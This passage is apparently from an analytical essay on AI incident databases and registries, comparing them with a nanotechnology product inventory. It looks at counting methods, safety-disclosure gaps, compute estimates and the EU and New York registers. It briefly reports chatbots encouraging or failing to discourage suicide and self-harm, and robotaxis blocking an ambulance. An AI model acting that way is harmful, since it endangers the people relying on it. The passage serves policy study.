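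Other events are hard to count. A translation tool can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and a recommendation algorithm can harm a society without an identifiable victim. Editors decide case by case what counts as one incident, so incidents vary enormously in size. Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software, while Incident 1473 covers one Texas student who reportedly posted a fake nude image of a classmate. The inventory's entries were uneven in the same way.

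Duplicates are a related concern, since editors must match each new article to the right incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests existing incidents for a new report but leaves the decision to editors. The 2026 guide warns editors that similar names don't prove that two records are the same, and that a mistaken merge is hard to undo.

Technical detail is often missing altogether because editors work from press stories, lawsuits and public statements, which rarely explain why a system failed. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the developer may not know, because customers can modify a system and logs can disappear. In the child-safety study, the reports on 112 of the 1,331 incidents (8.4%) didn't support any category of harm to an individual. The coders also agreed less about how a system had failed (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is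 perfect agreement) than about the harm (0.73), and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

Some events never reach the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. The database may be becoming slightly less dependent on journalists. Of the five latest reports on its home page in mid-November, one came from a news agency, and the others came from a Japanese city, a New York medical centre, Slovenia's medical chamber and Epoch AI.

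### The yearly total

Like the inventory's product count, the number of incidents is now cited as a statistic. Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual report, uses the AI Incident Database for its chart of incidents per year. Globaia, which keeps a smaller list, cites the Index's 2026 edition for a rise from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025. In Time magazine, Booth (2026) used the database's figures to support the statement that AI's potential to cause harm "has become clearer".

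The Index's figure for a given year isn't final when it is published. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that editors keep updating past years. Of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026, at least 53 happened before 2026, and 41 of those are dated 2025. If the Index counts incidents by the date they happened, these additions alone would raise its 2025 figure from 362 to 403, or 11%, within about three months of publication.

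Editors' interests also affect the total. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a review of that same batch, describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led to a deliberate search back through the local press. Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, accounted for 15 incidents, a tenth of the batch. Atherton says such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. They do suggest how many incidents an editor might find by reading the local news somewhere else.

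For a single kind of system, the number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of how much people use it, how often use causes harm, and what share of the harms reaches the database. If use doubles and the share that reaches the database rises from 2% to 3%, the count triples, although the system is as safe as before. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, including McGregor, make this argument in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) and recommend estimating harm and use separately. If use is growing faster than harm, each use is getting safer, even while the number of incidents rises.

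One team used the AI Incident Database to study chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The database had two matching incidents in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025. The 2025 incidents included three safety tests and three broad accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The team estimated that two harmful conversations lay behind the 2024 entries and between 10,014 and 110,025 behind the 2025 entries. Counting entries therefore gives a sixfold rise, while counting conversations gives a rise of at least 5,000-fold. Most of the jump almost certainly comes from the broad accounts, and it probably reflects what became public in 2025 more than what chatbots did that year.

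Press attention could raise or lower the incident count. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may also stop covering failures that have become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, considers both effects and suggests that under-reporting "heavily dominates". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for attention using Google search data, and for late reports using an estimate of the usual delay. These corrections seem worthwhile, but neither can account for harms that nobody reported.

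The OECD provides a rough denominator for AI incidents by comparing their coverage with all AI news. It reports on its site that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. This is only a weak reason not to be alarmed by the rising count, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

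The database's descriptions of itself are as mixed as the inventory's were. The guide advises researchers against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure, and says the database is weakest when people treat it as a complete census. Yet in June, McGregor (2026) called it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, and journalists are much more likely to repeat that description than the guide's cautions.

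### Compulsory reporting

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build incident collections and share them. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened, and McGregor blames liability. If a company writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyer can demand that account in court. McGregor advises in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's legal exposure. That might well make products safer, but it would not add to the public record.

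Reporting could be made compulsory, as France did for nanomaterials, but existing AI laws require it only in limited cases. California's SB 53 covers only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, and that New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow. The European Union's AI Act covers more companies, but their reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Regulators may therefore learn about serious events that no journalist has heard of, without any change in the public total.

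Automated vehicles show what broader rules can do. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues class these filings as direct measurement, their top tier of evidence. Although the press ignores most minor crashes, crash filings wouldn't replace the public database. Editors added ten American robotaxi incidents between May and July 2026, and only two of the titles describe a collision. The others include reports of robotaxis blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, driving onto light-rail tracks and entering a flooded road. A crash-reporting rule could easily miss most of these incidents.

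Governments could also start with security incidents, which McGregor suggests as an easier option because officials already collect reports of software flaws and companies are used to providing them. This is probably the most realistic first step, although it would do little for people harmed by a chatbot or misidentified by a facial recognition system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the proper scope of compulsory reporting as an unsolved question.

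## Registries of AI models and systems compared with the inventory

An AI registry is a list of AI models, systems or developers. It resembles the inventory more closely than an incident database does, because it includes systems that haven't harmed anyone. Researchers compile some registries from public information, as the Wilson Center did for nanotechnology. Governments are setting up others and legally requiring companies to supply the information.

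### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index is a free online list of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, presented the first edition as the first public database of such systems. For the latest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cut the number of agents and described each one in more depth. They used AI search tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30. An agent had to meet every condition on agency and practicality, and at least one on impact:

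- Agency: it does most of a task on its own, makes at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, can change things on a computer, and copes with vague requests.
- Impact: it attracts at least 10,000 web searches (or 20,000 "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub), its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer has joined one of several AI safety or transparency initiatives.
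- Practicality: it is a public product, needs no engineering skill to set up, and handles general tasks.

These rules are much stricter than the inventory's test of whether a claim "appears reasonable", and another team could apply them and get a similar list. They also exclude products that are "agents" only in their marketing, but they tilt the list towards big companies. AIAgentsList.com, a directory with looser standards, has more than 600 entries.

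Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, using websites, documentation and occasionally demos. Like the inventory's staff, they ran no tests. A colleague reviewed every field, and the researchers then gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded, and the companies behind four of the agents made substantive comments. Berube and colleagues had recommended that the inventory's staff write to companies too, which is feasible for 30 products, even though most companies don't reply.

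The best idea in the index is to distinguish two kinds of blanks. "None found" means that the researchers looked and found nothing public, while "None" means they confirmed the agent lacks the feature. The inventory makes no such distinction, so when an entry doesn't name the nanomaterial, a reader can't tell whether the manufacturer didn't disclose it or nobody looked.

The researchers looked for information in 45 fields for each of 30 agents and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Eight of the fields concern safety, and 135 of their 240 entries (56%) are missing, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had their own safety document, and the rest relied at best on documents about the underlying model. This matters because an agent can delete files or make payments, and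 tests of a chatbot's answers don't cover such actions. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

The University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* claims slightly more than the data support. It describes developers as "withholding evidence" of safety practices, but "None found" doesn't show that the evidence exists. A developer may never have run the tests, which would be worse. The headline also generalizes from thirty prominent agents to "most AI bots". It is probably still true, since the largest AI companies reported the most and smaller ones are unlikely to do better.

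Each edition is a snapshot, so old entries don't accumulate. The current edition stops at 31 December 2025, which is a long time ago in such a fast-changing market. Of the 30 agents, 24 had been released or gained major agentic features in the previous two years.

### Epoch AI's model database

Epoch AI often estimates values that the agent index would leave blank. Its database covers AI models from 1950 onwards. The most closely watched field is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, and lawmakers have used FLOP thresholds to decide which models to regulate.

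The entry rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* are loose. A model must have reliable documentation, it must learn, and someone must have actually trained it. Staff then mark a model as notable if it was state of the art, cost more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher), has over a million monthly users, has more than 5,000 citations, or was historically important. They can also mark other models that seem equally notable. About 30% of entries are marked as notable.

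Epoch AI's website is inconsistent about some of this. Its overview page sets the threshold at 1,000 citations and defines a "frontier" model as one of the top ten by training compute at release, while the documentation uses the top five. But unlike the inventory, the database has active curators, who run an automated search every week and try to add major models within two weeks.

According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) have a figure for training compute. Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2-70B is a good example of how Epoch's staff work out this figure, because Meta published enough information for them to use two methods.

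The first method counts the operations used in training. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. The total is about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other method starts from the chips. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time. Staff took 311.84 trillion operations a second as a chip's top speed and assumed that training reached 40% of it. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds, the speed and 0.40 gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results are within 9% of each other, and the entry seems to record roughly the midpoint, 8.1 × 10²³. (The documentation prints this as "8.1e+0", or about eight operations, but the utilization figure on the same page only works with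 the larger number.)

Most leading developers publish much less than this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than comments suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". From these, staff estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When they lack even a rough cost, they can compare a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6.

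Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out three confidence levels. Staff should be 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for a "Confident" entry, 10 for a "Likely" one and about 31 for a "Speculative" one. Charts on the site mark speculative entries with a small question mark.

This scale is better than the inventory's confidence rating because someone can check it. If developers later publish their real figures, about nine in ten "Confident" entries should be within a factor of 3 of them. But the scale also relies more on developers' own claims. An entry moves up when the developer discloses more, and staff treat figures as "Confident" when the developer reports them directly. Both calculations for Llama 2 use Meta's numbers, so their agreement shows only that those numbers are consistent. In the inventory, a manufacturer's own technical information gets a product no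 higher than the third category.

Blank fields are the weak point, because their meaning varies. A blank under training compute means there is no estimate, either because the information doesn't exist or because nobody has got round to making one. A blank under "Frontier model" apparently means "no", and a blank under "Base model" can mean that the question doesn't apply. Adopting the agent index's three labels would be an easy improvement.

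### A count near a threshold

The uncertainty matters most when people count models above a legal threshold. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. Staff had high-precision estimates for only nine and gave no number for eight. They couldn't rule out that another 22 models also met the threshold.

One of the 33, Inflection-2.5, is on the list because staff assumed it met the compute threshold. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the threshold. Staff rounded up because the model outperformed a predecessor that was at the threshold.

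People quote the count anyway. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* reports that it rose from 12 to more than 30 "in under two weeks". The rise can't reflect a burst of new models in May 2026, because the list already had 33 about a year earlier. The inventory's total was easy to misread in the same way.

### How much developers disclose

Both lists depend on what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual Stanford-based project, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. It identifies training data as among the most opaque areas, along with training compute, which Epoch AI estimates.

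The decline in transparency is less certain than its current low level. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the team changed its indicators for the first time since 2023 and scored several companies for the first time. Still, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, so the entry for a future Llama model may be based on much less evidence than Llama 2's.

The scores also varied widely around the average. Stanford Report (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, at around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports could disclose new information, which may explain some of the variation.

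### The EU database

A government can keep an official register and require companies by law to supply information for it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates one for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must register the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and its status. Public bodies that use these systems must register too.

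Anyone can look up most of this. The main exceptions are systems for policing, migration and border control, which go in a section that only authorities can see, and systems for critical infrastructure, which are registered nationally.

The status field sensibly addresses the problem of archived entries. The provider must record whether a system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, so curators don't have to guess from dead links. The field will work only if providers keep it up to date, and a company that has lost interest in a product may not.

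A provider can decide that its system falls under Annex III but isn't high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Act requires the provider to register that decision too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council restored it, and the final text keeps it but simplifies what must be registered. Parliament passed the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU published it on 24 July.

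Keeping the duty was the right decision. AI companies have a strong incentive to avoid the "high-risk" label and its obligations, so claims of exemption are the entries that most need outside scrutiny. Without registration, nobody outside a company would know it had claimed an exemption.

Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, so the public probably won't learn much from the database before then.

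### New York's list of developers

Registration under New York's RAISE Act starts much sooner, on 1 January 2027, but requires less. The Act applies to large frontier developers, roughly those that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

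The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company only has to name holders of 50% or more. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. They also share the cost of running the scheme.

The section does not require these developers to list their models, although the office can ask for more information. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will be short, and the companies on it will already be well known in the field. For information about the models, the public will have to rely mainly on the transparency reports that the Act separately requires, which Davis Polk describes as a duty on all frontier developers.

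The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The ban on operating without a statement gives companies a much stronger reason to file.

Here are the five questions for all of these lists:

| Question | The inventory | Agent index | Model database | EU database | New York list |
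|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it count? | Products with a nano-claim | Prominent general-purpose agents | Documented models that someone has trained | High-risk systems and claimed exemptions | Large frontier developers |
| Who supplies the information? | Mostly manufacturers, through advertising | Developers' public documents, plus a few corrections | Developers' publications, plus staff estimates | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Developers |
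| Who checks it? | Staff, without testing products | A second researcher, without testing agents | Staff, who rate the margin of error | Authorities, after registration | A state office |
| What happens to old entries? | Staff archive them, but the total seems to include them | Each edition starts afresh | They stay as history | Providers update their status | Developers renew every two years |
| How do people cite the total? | As the size of the market | As the state of "AI bots" in general | As the number of models above a legal threshold | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

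### The case for a government model registry

A government could not learn from either official register who is training the most powerful models and how. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was an early proposal for a registry that would provide this information. Developers of models at least slightly above GPT-4's level would have to give the government a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

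Hadfield and her colleagues mainly argue that officials know only what companies choose to disclose, which isn't enough to enforce export controls or write well-targeted rules. Governments already register securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, is a fuller proposal. As McKernon, Glasser and colleagues summarize it, developers would report a model before releasing it to the public.

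Epoch AI's list is good evidence for their side. Skilled researchers spent a lot of effort on 22 models and still couldn't tell whether they were above the threshold, a question each developer could have settled by disclosing one number.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Hadfield and colleagues reply that only the largest developers would register, and that an office in an existing department could run the scheme at first. This reply is convincing about the companies' costs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, and the cost of reporting facts a company already has is trivial by comparison. The government's costs are harder to dismiss, because the office needs people who can spot an implausible filing, and they are expensive to hire. New York's approach of charging the developers seems fair.

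Companies will also worry about trade secrets, and a government file on every leading model would be a tempting target for hackers. The proposal would keep commercial details confidential, leave the models themselves with their developers and make the registry highly secure. This mostly deals with the commercial worry, but the proposal doesn't discuss how secrecy would make errors harder to catch. Outside academics could audit the inventory because it was public, but if everything in a registry is secret, only its own staff can find the mistakes. Publishing the name, developer and release date of each model would reveal very little and let outsiders notice what is missing.

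The threshold for inclusion is the hardest part of a registry to design. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so a fixed threshold that covers a manageable number today will soon cover far too many. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold may match an older one above it. Rahman, Owen and You suggested in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) that thresholds may need to rise over time. A relative rule, such as registering the ten largest models, would keep the list short, but a developer couldn't tell whether its model qualified without confidential information about its rivals' models. Hadfield and colleagues proposed using both size and capabilities, which helps with efficient models, but someone would still have to keep updating the threshold. The least bad option is probably to give an office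 the power to revise it every year.

Hadfield and colleagues accept that most registrants will mean no harm, but they see this as an advantage because anyone who avoids registering would stand out. However, officials can notice a missing registration only if they know about the model from another source. The EPA used the inventory to see what its voluntary programme had missed, and a government registry would need a list like Epoch AI's for the same purpose. Such a list would still miss any model that its developer never announces.
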